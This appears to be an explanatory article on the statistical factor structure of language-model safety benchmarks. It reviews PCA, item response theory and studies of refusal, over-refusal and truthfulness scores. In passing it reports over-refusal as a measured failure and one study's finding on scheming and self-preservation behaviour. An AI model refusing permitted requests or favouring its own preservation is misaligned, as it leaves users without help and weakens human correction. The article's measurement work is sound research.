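# The factor structure of trustworthiness and safety benchmark suites for language models

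## What do these suites measure, and what is a factor structure?

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule. Researchers give the prompts to a language model, a program that writes text in reply to text, and count how often its replies meet some standard of safe behaviour, such as declining to explain how to build a bomb or avoiding an answer that rests on a stereotype. Each prompt with its scoring rule is called an item. A suite is a collection of benchmarks that its publishers report together, usually with a label on each part (toxicity, privacy, fairness) and sometimes with one overall score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) traces safety benchmarking to computer science's older habit of comparing systems on standardised tests.

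The factor structure of a suite is the pattern in which its scores rise and fall together from one model to the next. If models that do well on one benchmark reliably do well on another, a single unobserved variable, or factor, may account for both scores. Psychologists developed the methods for finding factors using people's scores on intelligence and personality tests. Here the methods are applied to language models, and the set of models in an analysis is called its panel. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran a panel of 192 models through eight safety benchmarks, to their knowledge the largest analysis of this kind so far.

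### Where the named dimensions come from

Many of the labels in use come from two suites from 2023 and 2024. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight perspectives: toxicity, stereotype bias, adversarial robustness, out-of-distribution robustness, robustness to adversarial demonstrations, privacy, machine ethics and fairness. The tests for these perspectives are very different. The stereotype bias test measured how often the models agreed with statements containing known stereotypes. The privacy tests included attempts to extract email addresses from the Enron archive, a public collection of company email. The out-of-distribution robustness tests included checking whether the models stayed accurate when the input was rewritten in Shakespearean English.

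*TrustLLM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) names eight dimensions of trustworthiness, drawn from a review of 600 papers. It includes tests for six of them: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. It discusses the other two, transparency and accountability, but does not test them. The paper reports results for 16 models on more than 30 datasets.

The two lists overlap but group some topics differently. DecodingTrust treats toxicity as a separate perspective, while TrustLLM includes it under safety, along with misuse, exaggerated caution and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). DecodingTrust also separates stereotyping from fairness, whereas TrustLLM includes it under fairness. Both teams chose these names before anyone had examined how the scores vary together across a large panel of models, so the names are best read as hypotheses.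 The scores are now out of date because they describe models from 2023 and early 2024.

HELM Safety, a Stanford suite, combines five existing benchmarks. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HelM Safety*, chose them to cover six categories of risk (violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception) and ran 24 models on them. The benchmarks are BBQ, HarmBench, XSTest, SimpleSafetyTests (100 plainly unsafe prompts) and AnthropicRedTeam (38,961 attempts to draw harmful replies out of a model). The BBQ score is accuracy. On the other four, two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, each scored every response, and the team averaged their scores. The overall score is the unweighted mean of the five benchmark scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether such a mean is justified depends a good deal on the factor structure. According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode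 Policy*, HELM, the software platform behind the suite, has added no new evaluations to its leaderboards since June 1, 2026.

### The benchmarks that recur

AdvBench, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are lists of harmful requests, and a model scores by refusing them. AdvBench (Andy Zou and colleagues, 2023) has 520 requests in the version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, and was designed as a common target for automated attacks on a model's refusals. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has 440 unsafe instructions, ten for each of 44 topics, and classes every response as refusal or fulfilment. Xie, Qi and colleagues also noticed that every AdvBench prompt is a command, which matters because phrasing alone can change whether a model refuses.

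Two benchmarks measure over-refusal, which is declining a request that has a safe and plausible answer. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) has 80,000 generated harmless prompts that models are likely to reject, including a hard subset of about 1,000, and another 600 toxic prompts to detect models that accept everything. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones (how to kill a Python process) and 200 unsafe counterparts (how to kill a person), all written by hand.

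The remaining three suites have little in common. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) has 58,492 multiple-choice questions on nine kinds of social bias. In half of them, the passage does not contain the answer, and the right choice is some version of "unknown". *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. "No comment" counts as truthful, so a model that always gave that answer would be perfectly truthful by the benchmark's definition. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. It reports 4,157 questions, while *ICCU* (2026) lists three subsets that add up to 3,668.

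A high score means that the model refuses more often on HarmBench but answers more often on OR-Bench. On WMDP, a high score means greater knowledge of dangerous topics, so the safer model scores lower.

### From scores to a correlation matrix

The analysis starts with a table that has one row per model and one column per item. For example, the table on Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page, taken from the HELM Safety leaderboard, has 81 models and 400 items, or 32,400 cells, each containing a 1 for a safe response or a 0 for an unsafe one. The table on Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* page has 81 models and 450 items. Averaging each model's cells within a benchmark produces the models-by-benchmarks score matrix, which has one column per benchmark.

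The next step puts all the columns on one scale. The analyst subtracts each benchmark's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which turns every score into a z, the number of standard deviations by which a model lies above or below the panel's average. The correlation between benchmarks j and k, over n models, is then

r = (z₁ⱼz₁ₖ + z₂ⱼz₂ₖ + … + zₙⱼzₙₖ) / (n − 1).

The correlation between two benchmarks is 1 if they place the models in exactly the same relative positions, 0 if there is no linear relation, and −1 if the positions are mirror images. Eight benchmarks give 28 correlations, one for each pair. The correlation matrix arranges these in a square grid with ones down the diagonal, and nearly everything in a factor analysis of benchmarks starts from it.

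The matrix contains no information about the wording of the items. Two benchmarks on unrelated subjects will correlate strongly if the same developers train hard for both. A benchmark can correlate with another only to the extent that models score differently on it. Stanford AIMS marks both HarmBench and XSTest as saturated, meaning that scores have bunched near the ceiling, leaving little variation to analyse.

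### Components and factors

Take an invented case. Benchmarks A and B correlate at 0.8, C and D correlate at 0.8, and every other pair correlates at 0.3.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) first finds the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most across models, with the squared weights adding up to 1. It then finds the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and continues this way until there are four components. Each component's weights form an eigenvector of the correlation matrix, and its variance is the matching eigenvalue. In this example, the first component has equal weights of 0.5 on all four benchmarks, and its variance is 1 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 2.4. The second has weights of 0.5 on A and B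 and −0.5 on C and D, and its variance is 1 + 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 1.2. The last two contrast A with B and C with D, and each has a variance of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The variances add up to 4 because each standardised score has a variance of 1, so the first component accounts for 2.4 out of 4, or 60%, of the total variance.

A loading is the correlation between a benchmark and a component, and equals the benchmark's weight times the square root of the component's eigenvalue. All four benchmarks load on the first component at 0.5 × √2.4 = 0.77. A reader who saw only these loadings and the component's 60% share of the variance would conclude that the analysis had found a single general safety score.

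But two factors generated these numbers. A and B each equal 0.894 times a factor F₁ plus their own noise, C and D each equal 0.894 times a factor F₂ plus their own noise, and F₁ and F₂ correlate at 0.375. The correlation is therefore 0.894² = 0.8 within a pair and 0.894² × 0.375 = 0.3 between tests from different pairs. We should expect a large first component from any set of tests with mostly positive correlations, so it is weak evidence for one underlying trait.

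Factor analysis assumes that a recipe of this sort produced the scores and works backwards from them to the factors. It splits each benchmark's score into a part shared with other benchmarks through the factors and a part specific to that benchmark. PCA makes no such split and assumes no cause behind the scores; it only recombines them. Because factor analysis models the shared part, it predicts correlations that can be checked against the data. For the invented matrix, the best single factor by least squares loads on every benchmark at 0.68, so it predicts a correlation of 0.47 between any two benchmarks. That is 0.33 too low for benchmarks in the same pair and 0.17 too high for benchmarks in different pairs. Two factors reproduce the correlations exactly.

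Any solution with two or more factors still has infinitely many equivalents, which the analyst reaches by rotating the axes while the benchmarks stay where they are. Here are the loadings on two factors in three versions:

| | Unrotated | Orthogonal rotation | Oblique rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.74, 0.50 | 0.88, 0.17 | 0.89, 0 |
| C and D | 0.74, −0.50 | 0.17, 0.88 | 0, 0.89 |
| Correlation between the factors | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |

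Rounding aside, all three versions reproduce the same correlations, so analysts cannot use fit to choose between them. They usually pick the rotation in which each benchmark loads strongly on as few factors as possible, since it is the easiest to interpret. An orthogonal rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, while an oblique one lets them correlate. Oblique rotation seems the better default for language models, because one round of safety training could easily shift several traits at once. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use oblimin, a common oblique method. The unrotated version can mislead because it looks like a general factor followed by a contrast. When every correlation in a matrix is positive, the loadings on the first principal component must all share one sign.

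If D's publisher counted failures instead of successes, D's correlations would become −0.3, −0.3 and −0.8, and its loadings would change sign but not size. The eigenvalues would still be 2.4, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2. A negative loading is therefore not evidence that a benchmark is flawed. A factor is general when all the benchmarks load on it in the same direction, and whether they do depends partly on which end of each scale its publisher calls safe.

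The average correlation between benchmarks depends on the direction in which each is scored. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, while each correlates negatively with the hard subset of OR-Bench, at values between −0.77 and −0.67. The mean of the three correlations is −0.18. When they reversed the OR-Bench score, using the same responses, the mean rose to 0.78.

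### How many factors to keep

Random scores also produce correlations, especially when the panel is small, so some eigenvalues will exceed 1 by chance. Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, estimates how large eigenvalues get by chance. The analyst generates many random datasets with the same number of models and benchmarks as the real one, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps a factor only if its real eigenvalue is larger than a set share, usually 95%, of the random eigenvalues of the same rank. The invented second eigenvalue of 1.2 could pass this test with 130 models and fail it with 20.

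Fit indices come at the problem from the other side, by measuring how badly a model with a given number of factors misses the observed correlations. Two of them recur. Both use χ², a measure of the total misfit that grows with the size of the panel, and the degrees of freedom df, which is the number of correlations minus the number of free parameters. (The two-factor recipe above has four loadings and one factor correlation to explain six correlations, so its df is 1.) The root mean square error of approximation is

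RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (n − 1))],

or zero when χ² is smaller than df. By convention a value below 0.06 is a close fit. The comparative fit index sets the model against a baseline in which no benchmark correlates with any other, marked here with a zero:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀).

Values above 0.95 conventionally pass. These cut-offs are rules of thumb, and the criteria often disagree, as they did for Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. Their RMSEA improved with every factor they added but never fell to 0.06. The index is known to have this weakness when there are few benchmarks.

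### Item response theory

Averaging a benchmark into one score treats all its items as equally hard and equally informative. Item response theory (IRT) drops that assumption. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model gives the response that earns the point is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the model's position on the latent ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which here has nothing to do with social bias. A model with θ equal to b passes the item half the time. Discrimination sets how sharply the probability of passing changes around that point. On an item with b = 0, a model at θ = 1 passes with probability 0.73 if a is 1 and 0.95 if a is 3. For a model at θ = −1, the corresponding probabilities are 0.27 and 0.05. The term "ability" can be misleading for safety tests. In a benchmark of harmful requests, a model passes an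 item by refusing, so θ is readiness to refuse and need not involve any skill.

The simpler Rasch model gives every item the same discrimination. Stanford AIMS fitted this model to 80% of the cells in each of its two tables and predicted the rest. Among the held-out cells, a safe response got a higher predicted probability of being safe than an unsafe one 92% of the time on HarmBench and 90% on XSTest. That is good prediction from one number per model and one per item, but it doesn't show that either benchmark is one-dimensional, because knowing which items are easy is enough to predict many of the responses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected equal discrimination on all eight of their benchmarks with a likelihood-ratio test. In each benchmark, the most discriminating items had roughly ten times the discrimination of the least discriminating ones.

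The multidimensional form replaces the single θ with several:

P = σ(aᵀθ + d) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + d).

The a's now serve as loadings, one for each latent dimension, and d sets how easy the item is (with one dimension, d = −ab). An analyst can fit this model to all the items at once, or estimate one θ per benchmark and run an ordinary factor analysis on those estimates. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rely mainly on the two-step method, using the 134 language models with complete data. This method assumes that no item depends on more than one ability. The one-step fit does not, but it requires estimating up to about 25,000 parameters from 134 language models, so they used it as a check.

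### What a factor analysis can settle

Factor analysis can help answer three questions: how many factors there are, what they are, and whether they cause the scores or only summarise them. It is best suited to the first, and the published analyses of safety suites reject a single factor.

Interpreting a factor requires knowing what the tests are meant to measure, as well as how they correlate. Psychologists look for convergent validity, which is evidence that measures of the same trait correlate, and discriminant validity, which is evidence that measures of different traits correlate less. Suppose A and B were both presented as privacy tests, and C and D as truthfulness tests. The invented correlations would then support both labels. If A and C were the privacy tests instead, the same correlations would count against the labels, because A would correlate more strongly with a truthfulness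 test than with the other privacy test. Even in the first case, if A and B were multiple-choice and a language model judged C and D, the two factors might reflect only the difference in test format. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe their own factor names as "summaries of loading patterns, not necessarily validated constructs".

It is even harder to tell whether a factor is a cause, because different causal explanations can produce identical correlations. The invented matrix came from two correlated factors. The same matrix would also result if one general factor influenced all four benchmarks with a loading of about 0.55, and two further factors, unrelated to it and to each other, each influenced one pair with a loading of about 0.71. The correlation would then be 0.55² + 0.71² ≈ 0.8 within a pair and 0.55² ≈ 0.3 between pairs. Only the second explanation includes a general safety trait.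 There may also be no trait inside the models, and the scores may correlate only because a few developers buy similar training data. Correlations across a panel of models cannot distinguish these explanations, but changing the training of one model and observing which scores move together might.

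## Do safety scores reduce to one general factor?

Safety scores do not reduce to one general factor in the broadest test so far. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave eight safety benchmarks to a large panel of models and found that one factor explains less than half of the differences between the models. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) then examined a single dataset, HarmBench, and found that one dimension is not enough there either. Two other studies report a single factor, and the choice of tests and models explains much of the disagreement.

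### Eight benchmarks, 134 models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one reply per model and item at temperature zero, where a model's output varies least. They scored each reply with the judge that the benchmark's publishers prescribe. Of their 192 models, 169 had replies on all eight benchmarks. The factor analysis used the 134 of these that also had a valid score on every item the team kept.

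Do-Not-Answer is a list of requests that a responsible model should decline. The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB) tests whether a model still behaves safely when the writing style changes. Health-ORSC covers health questions where a model can err by refusing too much or by helping too freely.

| Benchmark | What it tests, in the team's description | Items kept | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | refusing harm | 296 | refusal strictness |
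| SORRY-Bench | refusing harm | 438 | refusal strictness |
| AHB | refusing harm | 676 | refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | avoiding over-refusal | 1,318 | refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | truthfulness | 817 | truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | refusing harm | 802 | truthfulness |
| AdvBench | refusing harm | 520 | contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | contextual harm | 200 | contextual harm |

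The team estimated eight abilities for every model, one per benchmark, and factor-analyzed the correlations between them. A single factor fits these correlations poorly, although it explains 47% of the variance in the abilities and its typical loading of about 0.69, ignoring signs, is respectable for a general factor. The RMSEA is 0.32, more than five times the 0.06 that counts as a close fit. With 134 models and 20 degrees of freedom, that corresponds to a χ² of roughly 290, whereas a correct one-factor model would give about 20. Two factors explain 69% of the variance, but the CFI of 0.88 is still below the usual threshold of 0.95. Three factors explain 77% and raise the CFI to 0.97.

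Capability scores come closer than safety scores to reducing to one general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a factor analysis of ten common capability benchmarks across 156 models. Parallel analysis kept a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. It takes three factors to explain as much of the variance in safety scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) similarly finds that benchmarks with the same label rank models consistently for capabilities but not for safety.

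### What the three factors contain

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call their first factor refusal strictness. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB load on one end of it and the hard subset of OR-Bench loads on the other, as expected if models that decline more requests score higher on the first three and lower on the fourth. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, which correlate at 0.52, define the truthfulness factor. AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which correlate at 0.58, define the contextual harm factor.

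Refusal strictness correlates at 0.65 with contextual harm and at 0.01 with truthfulness. Despite the 0.65 correlation, the team treats refusal strictness and contextual harm as separate factors because AdvBench and Health-ORSC scores don't trade off against over-refusal the way HarmBench scores do.

The factor names fit their benchmarks loosely. Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests, but it is grouped with TruthfulQA. AdvBench helps define the contextual harm factor even though it consists of blunt commands with hardly any context. A factor with only two benchmarks also depends heavily on the correlation between them, and anything they have in common can produce that correlation. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks that the team scored by string matching.

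### Two factors or three?

The evidence for a third factor is weaker than the evidence for a second. Parallel analysis keeps three factors when it uses the same extraction method as the main analysis, because the third eigenvalue exceeds its counterpart in 1,000 random datasets and the fourth does not. The version based on principal components keeps only two, although it tends to keep too few.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also ran the one-step check, fitting multidimensional item response models directly to 5,055 items. They judged these models in two ways. First, they estimated the item parameters on four fifths of the language models and calculated how probable those parameters made the answers of the remaining fifth. Second, they used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which combines a measure of fit with a penalty for each extra parameter. Lower BIC values are better.

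| Factors or dimensions | Variance explained, benchmark level | CFI, benchmark level | Gain in held-out log-likelihood, item level | BIC, item level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | | | 582,104 |
| 2 | 69% | 0.88 | 14,718 | 570,869 |
| 3 | 77% | 0.97 | 6,794 | 573,025 |
| 4 | | | 2,286 | 582,976 |

Each gain is relative to the row above. The second dimension improves prediction a great deal. The third adds a little under half as much as the second, and the fourth adds one-third as much as the third.

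BIC is lowest at two dimensions, though three dimensions come close. A third dimension adds about 5,050 parameters. With 134 models, BIC adds a penalty of ln(134), or about 4.9, per parameter, for a total of roughly 24,750. The better fit lowers BIC by about 22,600, so the third dimension raises it by about 2,150 points overall. Adding the second dimension lowered BIC by more than five times that amount.

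Neither yardstick is ideal. BIC is a harsh judge of any model that needs thousands of parameters per dimension. Held-out prediction is probably too kind, since many of the held-out models have close relatives among those used for fitting, and a quirk of one model family can then look like a general dimension. (A third method, parallel analysis on the items themselves, allowed up to 22 dimensions, but it overcounts when items far outnumber models, and the team treats that figure as a ceiling.)

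The team therefore takes "at least two" dimensions as the robust result and uses three to describe the further structure. They write that they "cannot cleanly adjudicate between two or three dimensions", which seems right, but no criterion supports only one.

### Safety scores that fall as others rise

If there is a general factor of safety, the scores should at least correlate positively. Across all eight benchmarks as published, the average correlation between abilities is just 0.10.

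Some of the negative correlations come only from scoring direction, and reversing OR-Bench removes them. But AHB and TruthfulQA correlate at −0.56, and neither tests over-refusal. Models that better resist stylised harmful requests tend to give less truthful answers, at least as these judges score them. Reversing TruthfulQA would make this correlation positive, but the resulting factor would count falsehoods as safe behaviour.

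The correlation of −0.56 between AHB and TruthfulQA is also hard to explain with the three-factor solution. If AHB depended only on refusal strictness and TruthfulQA only on truthfulness, the two benchmarks would be almost uncorrelated, because the correlation between those factors is only 0.01. Either at least one of the benchmarks also loads on another factor, or the model leaves part of their relation unexplained.

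If an analyst insists on a single factor, the item-level model with one dimension gives the best available picture of what that factor would be. HarmBench loads on this dimension at 0.92, SORRY-Bench at 0.90 and OR-Bench at −0.64. A language model that scores high on it refuses a lot, including things it should answer, so a one-number summary of the suite would measure readiness to refuse.

### Is even HarmBench one thing?

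A suite deliberately mixes different tests, so it is perhaps unsurprising that one factor doesn't explain the scores across a whole suite. A single dataset of harmful requests is a much better candidate for a one-factor structure. Stewart and colleagues looked for a trait they call harmful refusal, the tendency to decline dangerous or policy-violating prompts, in the data behind the HELM Safety leaderboard. They used release 1.17.0, which had complete data for 81 models.

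Four of the suite's five datasets could plausibly measure that trait, but three turned out to be useless for this because nearly every model passes nearly every item. The average pass rates on those three, SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful half of XSTest, are between 0.92 and 0.94.

Item response theory can still spread out models near a ceiling. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) estimated one ability per model on each of six safety benchmarks. On Anthropic's red-team prompts, 67 of their 77 models scored above 0.95, yet those models' estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. But scores of 0.957 and 0.999 differ by only 42 answers in 1,000, so the order at the top depends on a few dozen prompts, which is little data for a factor analysis.

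That left HarmBench, which Stanford AIMS also lists as saturated. But Stewart and colleagues counted a reply as safe only if both of HELM's judges gave it full marks, and under that rule the pass rate is 0.67. The rule also removed 2 of the 400 items, leaving 199 standard items, which are direct requests for something harmful; 99 contextual items, which place the request in a longer passage; and 100 copyright items, which are requests to reproduce protected text.

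An initial check of the eigenvalues counted against a single factor, because several of them, not just the first, were larger than those from random tables with the same pass rates. For the main test, the team hid a random fifth of the cells in the models-by-items table, fitted each candidate model to the rest, and predicted the hidden cells. They repeated this with five different random splits, using twenty starting points per fit.

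The error measure was log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model had assigned to the actual outcome. Lower values are better. Predicting 0.67 for every cell would score about 0.63.

| Item response model | Dimensions | Held-out log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 |
| Rasch (equal discrimination) | 1 | 0.330 |
| Three-parameter (adds a minimum chance of passing) | 1 | 0.322 |
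| Two-parameter, items free to load on any dimension | 2 | 0.287 |
| Two-parameter, standard / contextual / copyright | 3 | 0.258 |
| Two-parameter, HarmBench's seven harm topics | 7 | 0.255 |

The best one-dimensional model scores 0.322, and the model with three named factors scores 0.258, where lower is better. The three-factor model did better in all five splits and from every starting point. It gives the true outcome a typical probability of 0.77, compared with 0.72 for the one-dimensional model.

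This is a moderate failure for the single dimension. Going from 0.63 to 0.322 covers about four fifths of the distance to 0.258, although a fair part of that comes from knowing which items are easy. One dimension is a decent approximation to HarmBench, but a more detailed model reliably beats it.

The 0.470 in the first row is suspect. The two-parameter model contains the Rasch model as a special case, so it should fit the training data at least as well if fitted successfully. Yet the published fit statistics imply a training log-likelihood of about −12,030 for the two-parameter model and −8,100 for Rasch. The approximate fitting procedure seems to have gone wrong, so comparing 0.470 with 0.258 exaggerates the case for several dimensions. Stewart and colleagues sensibly use the 0.322 for their main comparison. The case for several dimensions still holds in the Rasch models, which provide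 a cleaner test because they have the same form on both sides. Their loss falls from 0.330 with one dimension to 0.263 with three.

The seven-topic model predicts very slightly better than the three-factor model but needs 324 more parameters, so the team prefers the three-factor model. As in the eight-benchmark study, the evidence against a single dimension is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of dimensions.

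### The copyright items

Most of the separation between factors comes from copyright. The standard and contextual factors correlate at 0.785, while copyright correlates with the standard factor at 0.451 and with the contextual factor at 0.603. Similarly, in the seven-topic model, most harm topics correlate with one another at about 0.65 to 0.85, and copyright correlates with the rest at 0.34 to 0.64.

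Stewart and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that whether a model recites a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training. A model that never learned a song's lyrics will pass the item even if it has no inclination to refuse. HarmBench's score averages such items with ones that test whether the model will help someone make a weapon.

With the copyright items removed, a one-dimensional model scored 0.293 and a model with separate standard and contextual factors scored 0.278. The second model did better in all five splits, but the gap of 0.015 is less than a quarter of the gap on the full dataset. Both models also use the two-parameter form, which performed poorly with a single dimension on the full dataset, so a difference this small could be partly due to the fitting.

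The team claims only that some structure remains, not that there are two distinct traits. The same numbers seem to support a stronger reading, that most of HarmBench's departure from a single dimension comes from one quarter of its items and the rest are close to one-dimensional. These findings apply to HarmBench as HELM scores it, and the benchmark's original classifier might produce different passes and failures.

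### Studies that report a single factor

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, state that safety is unidimensional. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, and sampled ten replies to each. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, above the ratio of 3 they required. On a second dataset, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

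This result conflicts less with the other studies than it appears to. Every item in MultiJail is a harmful request, and only refusals score points. It has no harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse and no questions that invite false answers, the two kinds of item that split the eight-benchmark suite. Zhang and colleagues found that models which refuse one kind of harm generally refuse the others, which agrees well with the HarmBench results when the copyright items are excluded.

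Their 61 test-takers are also only 16 base models, most of them run at several sampling settings. Two settings of the same model differ by 0.044 in estimated ability on average, while different models with similar failure rates differ by 0.465, so the effective sample for finding factors is about 16 models.

They also simulated replies from models that differ on only one factor. The first component captured just 24% of the variance with one reply per prompt, but 73% with ten. Random variation in replies can therefore hide a strong factor at the item level. This may partly explain the weaker result on XSafety, where the team collected one reply per prompt. The benchmark-level figures of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues should be much less affected, since each ability there draws on at least 200 items.

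*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers some indirect support for a broad refusal factor. It compared five harm benchmarks on 13 open models. For only four of ten harm categories, scores for the same harm on different benchmarks agreed more closely than scores for different harms on the same benchmark. Harm categories would be hard to tell apart if a single readiness to refuse drove most of the scores, but shared scoring within each benchmark would have the same effect.

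*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) poses the more serious challenge because it tests much more than refusal. Petrova and Burden tested 24 models on 904 scenarios, many with several turns of conversation, that cover honesty, safety, manipulation, robustness, scheming and corrigibility (whether a model accepts correction and shutdown). They report a general alignment factor comparable to the general factor in human intelligence tests. Self-preservation was the notable exception because models that scored higher on it tended to score lower on everything else.

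If this result holds up, it is evidence that models that behave well in one situation tend to behave well in quite different ones, but there are three reasons for caution. First, the scenarios cover 37 behaviours, which is more than the number of models, so the correlation matrix is unstable. Second, one language model marked every scenario on the same five-point scale, so its overall impression of a model could raise all of that model's scores at once. Third, a reply had to be both appropriate and helpful to earn full marks, so every score partly reflects over-refusal, whereas the eight-benchmark suite measures over-refusal separately and finds a conflict.

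A large first component from a small panel of models is weak evidence of a general factor on its own. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) analyses tests of tool-using models together with capability benchmarks, across 18 models. The first component explained 48.7% of the variance, about the same share as the single factor in the eight-benchmark study. When the analysis used ranks, the share fell to 40.8% and parallel analysis retained no factors, so the paper does not infer a general factor.

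*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimates the reliability of an average safety score, meaning how well models would keep their rank if someone replaced the benchmarks, or the software around the model, with similar ones. The estimate is 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, but with only five models the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so the data are compatible with anything from a completely unreliable average to a very reliable one.

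### Could a weaker general factor sit above the others?

Safety scores could form several factors and still have a general factor above them. Psychologists who study intelligence also find several factors, such as verbal and spatial ability. Those factors correlate, and a general factor one level up can explain why.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, set out the arithmetic of such a second-order factor. Each first-order factor has a loading on the general factor, written γ, and the correlation between two first-order factors is the product of their loadings:

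φ₁₂ = γ₁ × γ₂.

The Schmid-Leiman transformation then divides each test's shared variance into a general part and a part specific to its group. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Culture around Systemic Change Survey* (2025), a study of a questionnaire for physics departments, describes the general part as what the first-order factors have in common.

The three HarmBench factors can serve as a trial. Their correlations are 0.785, 0.451 and 0.603, and solving for the loadings gives

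- standard: √(0.785 × 0.451 / 0.603) = 0.77
- contextual: √(0.785 × 0.603 / 0.451) = 1.02
- copyright: √(0.451 × 0.603 / 0.785) = 0.59

The contextual factor's loading of 1.02 is above the maximum of 1, since a factor can't share more than all of its variance, but the excess is small enough that estimation error could explain it. If so, the contextual factor is practically the same as the general factor. The general factor also accounts for about 59% of the variance in the standard factor and 35% in copyright.

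So a general factor of refusal within HarmBench is entirely possible, but these numbers can't confirm it. With three correlations and three unknown loadings, the model has no degrees of freedom left to test its fit, and almost any three positive correlations would have produced a solution. A proper test needs at least four first-order factors. The seven-topic model has 21 correlations, all positive, and would allow such a test.

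Even with more factors, a good fit would not be enough to establish the structure of safety scores. Hardy and colleagues compared several factor structures on six capability benchmarks and more than 4,000 language models, a far larger dataset than any safety panel. A second-order model and a model with freely correlated factors both had an RMSEA of 0.05. But in predicting held-out answers, the second-order model ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 94% of the time, compared with 73% for the freely correlated model. Flexible models can fit the quirks of a dataset, and the usual fit indices may not show it.

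A single general factor fits the correlations across the eight benchmarks less well. Refusal strictness and contextual harm correlate at 0.65, so in a one-factor model their loadings must multiply to 0.65. Since neither loading can exceed 1, refusal strictness must load at least 0.65. Truthfulness correlates with refusal strictness at only 0.01, so its loading can be at most 0.01 / 0.65, or about 0.015. A general factor could therefore account for the correlation between refusal strictness and contextual harm, but it would explain at most about 0.02% of the variance in truthfulness.

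The 0.01 is an estimate. If the 134 models were independent, a correlation near zero would have a standard error of about 0.09, so the true value might be as high as 0.18. At 0.18, the same calculation gives a loading of 0.28 and a share of 8%. The real uncertainty is larger, since the models are not independent and another oblique rotation would give somewhat different factor correlations.

Measurement error also shrinks correlations, which makes factors look more separate than they are. But none of these problems explains much of the negative correlation between AHB and TruthfulQA (−0.56). Rotation doesn't change the correlation between two benchmarks, and random error pulls correlations towards zero, so the true correlation is, if anything, more negative.

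The data could still support a general factor of declining harmful requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues group five of their benchmarks as a harm cluster, and the abilities within it correlate at 0.57 on average, which a common factor could well explain. Calling that factor general safety would mean excluding truthfulness from safety and treating over-refusal as a side effect of being safe.

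## How closely do safety scores follow general capability?

Some safety scores follow general capability about as closely as capability benchmarks follow one another, some are nearly unrelated to it, and some get worse as capability rises. Ren, Basart and colleagues measured this relation for dozens of safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing* (2024), a title that refers to presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. For example, if a truthfulness benchmark mostly measures general knowledge, a developer can raise its score just by training a larger model, and then advertise the higher score as progress on safety.

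### How to measure the relation

Ren and colleagues used 26 open chat models, which developers had trained to follow instructions, and ran a separate analysis on 27 base models, which had not had that training. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run every model on twelve capability benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, common sense, logic, medicine and mathematics.
2. Standardise each benchmark's scores into z values.
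3. Find the first principal component of the twelve columns, which supplies a weight w for each benchmark.
4. Give each model a capability score, c = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂.
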